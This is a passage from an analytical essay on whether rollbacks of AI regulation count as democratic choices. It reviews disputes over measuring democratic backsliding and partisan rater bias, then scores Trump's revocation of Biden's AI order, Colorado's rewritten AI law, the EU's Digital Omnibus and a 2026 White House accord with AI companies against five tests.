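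Many participants must have found both sides persuasive and still wanted certification. However, the University of Maryland (2025) describes the proposal as a government test for AI programs that make decisions about people, for instance in hiring and health care. People who want such a test may not want a licence for frontier models. Participants also had only a few minutes with short arguments, and no chance to question an expert or hear from a neighbour who disagreed.

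A deliberative poll provides that chance. Researchers choose participants at random and ask for their opinions, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then ask for their opinions again. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one online with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effect on society. But they were discussing how chatbots should behave, and people can come to like chatbots more while still wanting strict rules for the companies that make them. Meta, which sells AI products, also helped choose the subject.

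Researchers could apply the same method to the FRONTIER Act. Participants would hear from developers, state legislators and people harmed by AI systems, then decide whether they would trade their state's reporting law for a federal power to suspend models. If support for the trade rose after the discussion, opposition to preemption might partly reflect a lack of information. If support fell, Congress would have less reason to call the opposition uninformed.

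### Did voters correct the policy?

The argument that voters corrected the policy is that large majorities in polls wanted more regulation, the administration kept trying to reduce it, and in November voters gave Democrats control of Congress, where they can now block preemption. But Congress had already refused to pass preemption under Republican control, so legislators had listened to voters on that issue before the election. Trump, who made most of the cuts to regulation that took effect, was not on the ballot.

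Voters also knew little about what AI agents had done inside government systems or what the testers had found, and many were voting mainly about prices. Their lack of knowledge does little to support the case for deregulation, though. On the consent view, people who know too little to approve a policy have not approved it, and the better-informed groups in these surveys still mostly wanted more rules. What voters did not know matters more for deciding what the government should do next. They were fairly clear that it should not do less, but they gave hardly any indication of what it should do instead.

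Democrats therefore need to be as careful about claiming a mandate for a particular AI law as Republicans should have been about the moratorium. Wanting cheaper electricity does not amount to approving an auditing system for developers. The new majority can still propose one, but it would have to win support for it openly, with a separate vote and an honest estimate of its cost.

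## Can a measure of erosion be fair to all parties?

After a change of majority, each party can gain by claiming that the other weakened AI oversight. An indicator (a defined, repeatable measurement) could help people check such claims, but a biased one would only reflect which party is in power. Nobody has measured AI oversight long enough to know how an indicator would work. The closest precedent is the measurement of democratic backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions by the people in power. Political scientists disagree about how much of the recorded backsliding is real and how much reflects a change in the people who record it.

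### Less democracy or stricter experts

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to rate the countries they study on hundreds of indicators. Freedom House, an American organisation, also relies on experts. Both recorded a modest fall in the world's average level of democracy during the 2010s.

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), checked whether facts that take little judgement to record show the same fall. They built an index of 12 indicators, most of which concern elections:

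- the share of adults who may vote
- the winner's share of the presidential vote and of seats in the legislature
- how long the ruling party has held office, and whether it lost the last election
- how competitive elections for the executive and for the legislature are
- whether several parties could compete, and whether there were violations such as suspended elections
- whether the constitution limits the leader's terms and has rules for succession and dismissal

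Their index did not fall. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Leaders tried to evade term limits in 60 of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, with no clear trend. Governments did jail more journalists, but fewer were murdered for their work. If larger countries count for more, the index falls from about 2018, but that result depends heavily on India and China.

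Little and Meng suspect that experts have become stricter. If democracy falls by one point while experts become two points stricter, their average score falls by three. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for an expert who is always stricter than her colleagues, but it assumes that nobody's standards change over time. Heavy news coverage of backsliding might change everyone's standards at once. They also criticise Polity, another index, which cut the American score after Trump's election in 2016 from 10 to 8, a lower score than the country had before women could vote.

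They accept that leaders may instead have found subtler ways to weaken democracy, which their index would not detect. They doubt that this explains much, because if leaders were good at it, they should be winning more elections, and they are not. That argument would not apply to AI. A government can lose the ability to oversee developers without gaining votes from it, so election results could not be used to detect the loss.

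### V-Dem's tests for bias

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), defended V-Dem, which several of them help to run. They looked for traces that growing pessimism should leave in the data:

- Pessimism should lower scores almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, scores clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and did not clearly change in more than 100.
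- Experts who had become stricter might go back and lower their old scores. Fewer than 1.4 per cent had changed any score since 2019, and those who did showed no consistent tendency to lower them.
- A shared bias should make countries' scores move together. If anything, their yearly changes had become less alike.
- Experts might disagree in systematic ways. They did so on whether elections were free and fair, which is a vague question, but not on whether a party boycotted an election.

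Knutsen and colleagues also argue that "objective" data involve more judgement than the name suggests. In one of Little and Meng's main sources, pairs of coders agreed on facts about elections 83 per cent of the time on average, and only 58 per cent on the hardest question. A measure can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. For example, everyone can agree that North Korea has "Democratic" in its official name, but that doesn't make it a democracy. Counting AI rules is just as repeatable, but it misses Government B's staff cuts.

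The tests make a uniform worldwide bias unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a bias that affects only the countries in the news, which might well include the United States. The test of old scores is also limited, because an expert who has become stricter but leaves her old scores unchanged will produce the false decline that worries Little and Meng. In their reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they welcomed the tests but said that none directly examined a bias that changes over time.

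*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) came closer with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked a random half about the world before asking about their own country, to bring any pessimism to mind, and reversed the order for the others. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), experts asked about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Oddly, being asked about the world first did make experts gloomier about their country's restaurants, which they rated at 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the others.

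This is only partly reassuring. The order of the questions can remind experts of their pessimism, but it cannot show how they would have rated a country without it. With only 334 experts, the results are also compatible with an effect nearly three times as large. In a separate calculation, Marquardt and colleagues predicted that experts like those in their survey would record an average change of −0.03 in their countries' scores, and that equally optimistic experts would record +0.04. That gap is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but it is larger than the average change these experts had actually recorded, which was also −0.03. It is unclear whether pessimism lowers the scores, since watching democracy decline at home may make an expert pessimistic about the world.

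In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Daniel Weitzel and colleagues take a middle position. They used observable facts to predict the scores of three democracy indices, and found that backsliding began later and was milder than some of those indices suggest.

The dispute matters a great deal for the United States, which, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem scores election indicators only in national election years, so they did not change in 2025 and the whole fall came from other indicators (V-Dem, 2026). An index of election results would have missed the fall, and would count any later defeat of the president's party as a sign of health. People can call the fall an artefact or damage that election results do not reveal, depending on whether they trust the experts. A measure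 of AI oversight would face the same argument, with far less data to settle it.

### How partisans judge the same facts

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, has surveyed experts and the public on the state of American democracy since 2017. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that experts' average rating, out of 100, fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. The public disagrees along party lines. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) gives average ratings of 43.6 from Democrats and 58.5 from Republicans in September 2025, the widest gap in the series. The experts' average that month was 54.

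In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) used earlier surveys to check whether the experts were alarmist. The experts rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did. Those who had worked for V-Dem or who often posted about democracy on Twitter were not clearly gloomier than their colleagues.

Experts did, however, see particular problems much as Democrats did. The surveys asked about 30 principles, such as whether courts can limit the president. Experts' answers had a correlation of about 0.80 with Democrats' answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their correlation with Republicans' answers was much lower, and it fell sharply after the 2020 election. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say this could be because most experts probably lean Democratic or because Democrats judged these matters more accurately. Their data cannot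 distinguish between these explanations, partly because the researchers do not ask experts which party they support.

Experiments can test how partisanship affects people's judgement by keeping the facts the same and changing only the party. In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic actions such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate for this reason when that meant voting for the other party.

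Those voters may have recognised the violation and decided that other things mattered more. In survey experiments in the United States and 22 democracies, *Rationalizing Democracy* (Krishnarajan, 2023) found that people tended to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served policies they liked, and lawful behaviour as undemocratic when it served policies they disliked. This is a bigger problem for anyone measuring erosion, because someone who dislikes deregulation might sincerely see a lost safeguard where a supporter sees an ordinary repeal.

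Political loyalties can affect what people think they saw. In *They Saw a Protest*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) showed 202 American adults the same video. They told half that it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the rest that it showed a protest outside a recruitment centre against the military's ban on openly gay soldiers. People with similar values disagreed about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened passers-by when they thought they were watching different protests.

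### An index that favoured lighter rules

If most experts lean left, an index of erosion might treat deregulation too harshly, but an index can also favor deregulation. From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that eventually ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. In 2008 the Bank's own evaluators found that seven of its ten indicators were based on the assumption that less regulation was always better. Others gave higher scores for rules, such as those that protect minority shareholders. One indicator gave lower scores to countries that made it harder to dismiss workers, and the Bank dropped it from the ranking after trade unions and others objected.

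The index could also appear partisan without anyone intending it. Chile's rank fell under Michelle Bachelet, a socialist president, and rose under Sebastián Piñera, a conservative. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile because changes in the method had contributed to these swings. Researchers at the Center for Global Development recalculated the scores with a constant method, and most of the swings disappeared. Romer later said he had seen no signs of deliberate manipulation.

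The law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business* under pressure from senior managers. The changes raised China from 85th place to 78th at a time when the Bank wanted its members, including China, to approve more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, denied the report's account of her role. The Bank also found irregularities in the data for Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and ended *Doing Business* the same month the report came out.

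A government that wants credit for its AI policy would have similar reasons to pressure whoever scores it, particularly if it also pays them. The Bank's new index, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It scores public services and the quality of regulation as well as the burden on firms, and the Bank publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can repeat the calculations.

### Scoring AI governance

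Two schemes from 2026 show how far researchers have got with measuring AI governance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary promises of frontier AI developers. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, including accountability and whether outsiders can correct or halt an AI system. For example, it rates the American medical device regulator "strong" for accountability, partly because the regulator can recall a device.

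Rost devised the framework and made all 36 ratings alone, so nobody knows whether another analyst would agree. Rost acknowledges this, marks the borderline ratings and lists findings that would refute the paper's conclusions. If a second analyst agreed as often as the coders of election facts did, about six of the 36 ratings would differ, which could easily change the ranking of two similar arrangements.

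Prabhakar and colleagues score whole collections of official policies in seven countries and the European Union. They link each score to the provision that supports it and record their search for sources, any missing evidence and a cutoff date. They also assess public benefit and innovation separately from risk, so a reader can see when a government gains on one and loses on the other. These records would make it straightforward to test reliability by having two teams score the same policies independently and comparing their results.

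Neither scheme was designed to measure change under different parties. To do that, researchers would have to score the same country before and after several changes of government. They would also need to check whether their raters treat both parties alike. Agreement among the raters wouldn't show this, because raters who share the same politics might agree almost perfectly and all be biased.

### When most flagged cases are harmless

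When real erosion is rare, even a decent measure raises mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 rollbacks of AI rules are real erosion, and a measure flags 80 per cent of real cases (its sensitivity) and clears 80 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity). It will flag 26 rollbacks, but only eight of them will be real erosion.

An unbiased measure can still make a party that deregulates often look worse than it is. Suppose one party makes 100 rollbacks and its rival makes 20, and two of each party's rollbacks are real erosion. The measure will flag about 21 of the first party's rollbacks and about five of its rival's. A newspaper that counted flags would report that the first party had done four times as much damage, although both had done the same amount.

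Statisticians can correct for this if they know the error rates. They subtract 20 per cent of the number of rollbacks from the number of flags, then divide by 0.6, the difference between the 80 per cent chance of flagging real erosion and the 20 per cent chance of flagging a harmless rollback. The first party's 21.2 expected flags become (21.2 − 20) ÷ 0.6 = 2 cases of erosion, and the rival's 5.2 become (5.2 − 4) ÷ 0.6 = 2. But a small error in the assumed rates can make the result badly wrong. If the measure actually flagged 15 per cent of harmless rollbacks instead of 20, the formula would give the first party about minus six cases. Estimating the error rates accurately requires many cases that everyone agrees are or are not erosion, and AI policy has few.

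Partisan raters add a different error. Suppose the Blue and Green parties each make 100 rollbacks, and ten of each party's rollbacks are real erosion. Every rater catches 80 per cent of the real cases but wrongly flags 10 per cent of her own party's harmless rollbacks and 30 per cent of the other party's. The table shows the expected number of flags, assuming raters make their mistakes independently.

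| Who decides | Flags for Blue | Flags for Green |
|---|---|---|
| One Blue rater | 17 | 35 |
| Two Blue raters, who must agree | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| One Blue and one Green rater, who must agree | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The single Blue rater flags 52 of the 200 rollbacks, as many as an unbiased rater with 80 per cent specificity would. Her overall accuracy is also the same, so an audit that checked only accuracy would miss her bias. Adding a second Blue rater reduces false flags, but the parties are still treated unequally. A mixed pair treats both parties alike, and about 70 per cent of the rollbacks it flags are real cases, but it misses 36 per cent of real cases, compared with 20 per cent for a single rater.

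With error rates like these, a measure is more useful for choosing which decisions to investigate than for ranking governments. An audit office could examine the 26 flagged rollbacks, hear from the officials involved, and clear most of them before anyone published a total.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection is to fix the scoring rules in advance, and medical research offers some evidence that this works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials funded by the American government's heart institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, but the drop suggests that researchers had often chosen flattering results when they had more freedom over what to report. Fixed rules for scoring AI policy would also prevent swings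 like Chile's.

However, governments can study fixed rules and work around them, much as Peterson fears for AI inside agencies. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a statistical test for invented vote counts, which stops working once officials know about it. Scorers could revise their rules periodically, perhaps every four years, and apply the new rules to old decisions too. That would be expensive, but it would show whether a change in a score came from the government or from the method.

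Hiding which party made a decision addresses the bias that Kahan and colleagues found. A clerk could remove names and dates from each decision, so that a rater reads, for example, only that a government ended a duty to report safety tests and kept its testing centre. This will often fail, since anyone who follows AI policy will recognise this one as the revocation of Biden's order. Removing details can also hide whatever made a decision dangerous, such as a budget cut the same week. Scorers can check how well the party is hidden by asking raters to guess it. They can also give raters an invented decision, telling half that Republicans made it and the rest that Democrats did. A consistent difference between the two groups' scores would reveal bias even if nobody knew the correct score.

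When raters can tell which party they are judging, panels with members from different parties help. V-Dem has five or more experts rate most indicators, which protects against one eccentric rater but not against a view they all share. *Are Judges Political?* (Sunstein and colleagues, 2006) found that American appeals judges appointed by different parties voted more alike when they sat together than when they sat only with appointees of their own party. Mixed panels can also make results harder to dismiss. *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, on the opinion site Liberty Nation, attacks Bright Line Watch partly because a media-rating site calls the group left of centre. But parties may send loyalists instead of experts, and a panel that needs agreement can deadlock. The Federal Election Commission often deadlocks because it needs four votes to act and no more than three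 of its six members may belong to one party.

A fair scheme also has to ask the same questions about every increase in regulation as about every cut. *Doing Business* shows what can go wrong otherwise. Scoring both adds work, because governments may pass many more AI rules than they repeal. The parties may still score differently. If one party does more damage, a fair measure will show that, and that party will call the measure biased.

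Finally, scorers should publish their disagreements. V-Dem releases each expert's scores under an anonymous number and reports how uncertain its estimates are, which has let both critics and defenders test for bias. V-Dem does not publish the experts' reasons, though, and Little and Meng quote the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who complain that outsiders must accept such scores "on faith". Publishing reasons would answer that complaint, but it could identify raters and expose them to pressure from officials or developers. It would also produce messier headlines than a single number. Still, if Democratic and Republican raters agreed that closing a testing programme was a serious loss but disagreed about the repeal of a reporting duty, legislators could act on the closure straight away and focus their debate on the duty.

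## Four decisions judged by each test

Single decisions are easier to judge than a government's whole record. Of the four below, two came from a Republican president, one from a Democratic governor and a bipartisan majority, and one from the European Union, where many parties share power.

### Trump revokes Biden's order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. Its strictest provision required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The requirement lasted about a year, and hardly any model had reached the threshold when Trump ended it.

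Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. The same document rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

Republicans had given a more specific reason in their 2024 platform, which claimed that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation". Critics also objected that Biden had stretched a law about industrial production to cover product safety without asking Congress. But the revocation ended the government's legal right to see developers' safety tests, and Trump put nothing in its place for 17 months.

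In June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models. It restored only part of what he had ended, since Biden had required developers to report. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade outlet, nevertheless calls the change "a full circle". According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order calls for officials to get a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Newsday reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, but he added that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

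The public cannot compare the replacement with the original because the White House has kept its framework for the reviews secret. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling", but could not establish whether the reason was national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

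### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and would have made companies assess those systems and take steps to keep them from discriminating. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it, but he voiced concerns and asked for revisions the same year, according to the National Law Review (2026). Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

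Under Colorado's new law, companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that they also no longer have to conduct impact assessments. From January 2027, they will instead have to keep documentation and inform consumers when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. Consumers also gain some rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

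The new law's defenders include Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic Senate majority leader, who sponsored both laws and called the 2024 version "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026). Technology companies had warned that the 2024 law's costs would drive business out of the state, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between them and groups that wanted more consumer protection. Defenders can also argue that a notice is more useful to a rejected applicant than an assessment that a company writes about itself.

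The best argument against the rewrite is that discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a hiring program rejects 60 per cent of qualified women and 50 per cent of equally qualified men. A rejected woman who receives a notice learns that software played a part, but not that the gap exists, because it appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. The old law would have made companies look for such gaps in advance.

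Colorado also made the change under pressure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had challenged the 2024 law in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a judge blocked enforcement while the case continued. The state's attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. According to Goodwin, concern led to a bipartisan committee that recommended the changes, and the administration's campaign against state AI laws was one sign of that concern. Federal pressure probably had some effect, but Polis had asked for revisions before Trump was elected.

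### The EU delays its high-risk duties

The European Union likewise changed rules that had not yet taken effect. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and record-keeping on high-risk systems, and most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation dated 8 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), came into force six days before that deadline.

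Stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, a year later than before. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says these bans apply from 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office gains a larger enforcement role. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause on regulation.

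The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the aims are to lighten the burden and remedy "acknowledged implementation challenges". The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and some governments had not yet chosen an authority to enforce the rules. Defenders argue that starting on time would have imposed costs on companies before they knew how to comply. Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the delay because people would face unregulated systems for longer. The delay also disadvantages companies that paid to prepare on time, and those that did not may hope for another postponement.

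The delay has a less obvious drawback, because the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells a hiring program in 2027 can therefore benefit from the delay long after it ends.

Legislators had time to study the plan, which the European Commission published on 19 November 2025, and they changed it. The Commission wanted to link the new start dates to the completion of the standards, but Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates. However, the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, and members who opposed the delay knew that rejecting it would let the duties begin within weeks, before the standards were ready.

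### Six companies sign an accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

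The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the fullest case for the accord. Auditors may find a flaw in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt, and companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If an accident happens, the audits may help a court tell recklessness from bad luck. The promises may also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead the public. Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that existing law already punishes negligent developers, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports. Safety advocates reply that the punishment comes only after the damage is done.

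Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence, so a company could hire a firm to audit controls that the firm helped design. Desai runs an auditing firm and would profit from stricter standards, but she is right about the text. The Cato Institute worries instead that the accord gives the executive wide discretion, because it sets no limits on how the government may punish a company that breaks its promises. The minister in Government D has similar discretion.

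Democrats have used the same approach. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with Order 14110. Sanger also credits Trump's accord with placing outside experts inside the companies, but the passages in The Tribune promise only an external auditor or evaluator.

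According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will write these standards themselves.

### The verdicts

| Test | Biden's order revoked | Colorado's rewrite | EU Omnibus | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful procedure | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
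| Reversibility | Doubtful | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Retained capacity | Fail | Doubtful | Pass | Doubtful |
| Informed consent | Doubtful | Pass | Pass | Doubtful |
| Limits on any majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All four decisions pass the tests of lawful procedure and limits on majorities. Presidents may revoke their predecessors' orders and sign statements with companies, and legislatures passed the other two measures by ordinary votes. None of the decisions stops later lawmakers from acting. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market, so revoking Biden's order had not removed all of the US government's power to stop a model.

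The tests give the most conflicting results for the revocation. It was lawful, but it fails the capacity test because Trump ended a legal right to information without replacing it. The testing centre survived and developers kept giving it models, but a developer with an alarming test result could now keep it private, which mattered more as models improved.

Reversibility is doubtful. A later president could restore the duty by signing a new order, but only if Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Defense Production Act in force, and the new majority in Congress cannot override a veto on its own. Consent is doubtful because voters heard a clear promise to revoke the order but no account of what officials would stop learning. Trump's formal notice to Congress, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), is dated 17 March 2025, eight weeks after the revocation.

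Colorado does better on consent because the legislature debated the change openly in a separate bill. A lawsuit only asks a court to apply the law, so it is not coercion. The change is also reversible, because the legislature meets every year and the harm would build up gradually over many decisions. Restoring the old rules could still be slow, since the 2024 law gave companies 21 months to prepare, and Congress could prevent it through preemption. Colorado is weakest on capacity, because the attorney general can still investigate but will depend more on complaints from people who may not realise that anything is wrong. Nobody will know how well that works until the notices start in 2027.

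The Omnibus passes every test, although not equally well. The duties return on fixed dates even if nobody acts. The exemption for older systems is a flaw, but legislators could remove it, and the Omnibus itself took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. On consent, the lack of an impact assessment counts against the Omnibus, but members had the text for months and changed important parts of it.

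The accord repealed nothing, so it is not deregulation, and Congress can replace it with a law whenever it has the votes. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord is doubtful on capacity because the auditors' findings go to company directors and officials have no right to see them. The government knows no less than it did before the accord, but it may wrongly conclude that somebody else is handling the problem. The accord is also doubtful on consent. Trump said openly that the companies would police each other, but nobody can know how much oversight the accord provides until "independent" and "robust" have agreed meanings.

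Anyone who thinks no neutral line exists will question the baseline for these verdicts. Colorado's old law had never taken effect, and neither had the EU duties that the Omnibus postponed. Only the revocation removed oversight that was already in force, though Colorado permanently removed much of what its enacted law would have required. The table counts both what the state can see and do now and what it was about to gain. If only duties already in force count, Colorado's capacity mark changes to a pass.

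### Three ways to combine the tests

Under the strictest rule, a decision counts as a democratic choice only if it passes every test. Under a milder rule, any clear failure is a warning that calls for an investigation but does not settle the matter. If every verdict were either a pass or a fail, both rules would flag the same decisions and differ only in what happened next. But some verdicts here are doubtful. A decision with a doubtful verdict and no clear failures does not count as a democratic choice under the strict rule, yet it sets off no warning under the milder one.

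The third way is to rank the tests and use the result of the highest-ranked one that gives a clear answer. This works only if a pass can be final. If a decision that passes one test must still pass the next, failing any test is enough to reject it, and the ranking makes no difference.

| Rule | Biden's order revoked | Colorado's rewrite | EU Omnibus | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every test must be passed | Not cleared | Not cleared | Cleared | Not cleared |
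| Any clear failure is a warning | Warning | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Ranked, procedure first | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Ranked, capacity first, then reversibility | Not cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |

The Omnibus is the only decision whose verdict never changes. Colorado's rewrite and the accord fail only under the strict rule. The revocation passes only if lawful procedure comes first, but then every other lawful decision passes too, which makes the remaining tests pointless. Putting the limits on majorities first would have the same effect here, since all four decisions respect those limits.

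Two of these results could easily change. If the notices in Colorado lead to useful complaints, Colorado's capacity mark becomes a pass and its decision is cleared under all the rules. If members of Congress drop the FRONTIER Act because they think the accord is enough, the accord will have kept the government from gaining information and powers, and its capacity mark would arguably become a fail. The accord would then set off a warning. It would no longer be cleared if capacity is ranked first, but would still be cleared if reversibility is.

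The strict rule also raises too many false alarms. Suppose each of the five tests wrongly fails a harmless decision 10 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. A harmless decision would then pass all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the rule would flag about 41 per cent of harmless decisions. The true figure would be lower because real errors would overlap. A critic who misjudges an agency's capacity will probably also misjudge how fast it can recover. Under the same assumptions, requiring two failures would reduce the 41 per cent to about 8 per cent, but it would also clear the revocation, which clearly fails only one test.

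A mixed rule therefore makes the most sense. Breaking the law, or abolishing the last power to act, should be enough to condemn a decision. A clear failure on reversibility, capacity or consent should lead to an investigation and oblige the government to explain itself. Investigators with time for only one question should ask about capacity, because a decision is reversible in practice only if somebody notices that it went wrong. Under this rule, Trump would owe the public an explanation for the revocation. He might have a good one if his officials could show that developers kept sending the testing centre everything the old duty had required, because the practical loss would then be small.

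### Swapping the parties

Every mark in the revocation column should stay the same if the parties were swapped. In that case, a Republican president would have created the reporting duty in 2023, and his Democratic successor would have revoked it on her first day along with 77 other orders, explaining the batch mainly with complaints about Republican climate policy. Seventeen months later, she would have set up voluntary reviews and kept the details secret. Officials would still have lost the power to demand test results, even if some people trusted her to regulate later because her party usually favours regulation.

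Trump's party had promised the repeal before the election. If the imaginary Democrat's party had not, she would deserve a worse mark for consent. The lower mark would be for her conduct, and a Republican who had promised nothing would deserve it too.

In the reversed Colorado case, a Republican governor signs the same rewrite, sponsored by Republican leaders, after a Democratic administration's Justice Department and a company owned by a Democratic donor have sued the state. Many Democrats who saw Polis as a pragmatist under attack would probably suspect this governor of doing the industry a favour, and many Republicans might complain that Washington had bullied a state. The evidence on both points would be the same as for Polis, including a request for revisions two years earlier and long negotiations with consumer groups, so this governor should get the same marks.

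The consent verdict would need to be reconsidered if the governor and the president belonged to the same party. A state's leaders can use a lawsuit between allies as an excuse to drop a law they no longer want to defend. Investigators would then want to know whether the two sides had agreed on the outcome in advance, whichever party they belonged to.

Under the swap, a Democrat may consistently object to the revocation and accept the rewrite, because Trump used his signature to end a duty that was in force, while Colorado held an open vote before replacing one that had never applied. To stay consistent, she must also object if a Democratic president ends a similar duty in the same way. A Republican who defends the revocation because presidents may undo their predecessors' orders must likewise accept it if a Democrat revokes Trump's June 2026 order in 2029. That revocation might get a milder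 capacity mark than Trump's, but only because the reviews he set up are voluntary, so ending them would take away no legal right to information.
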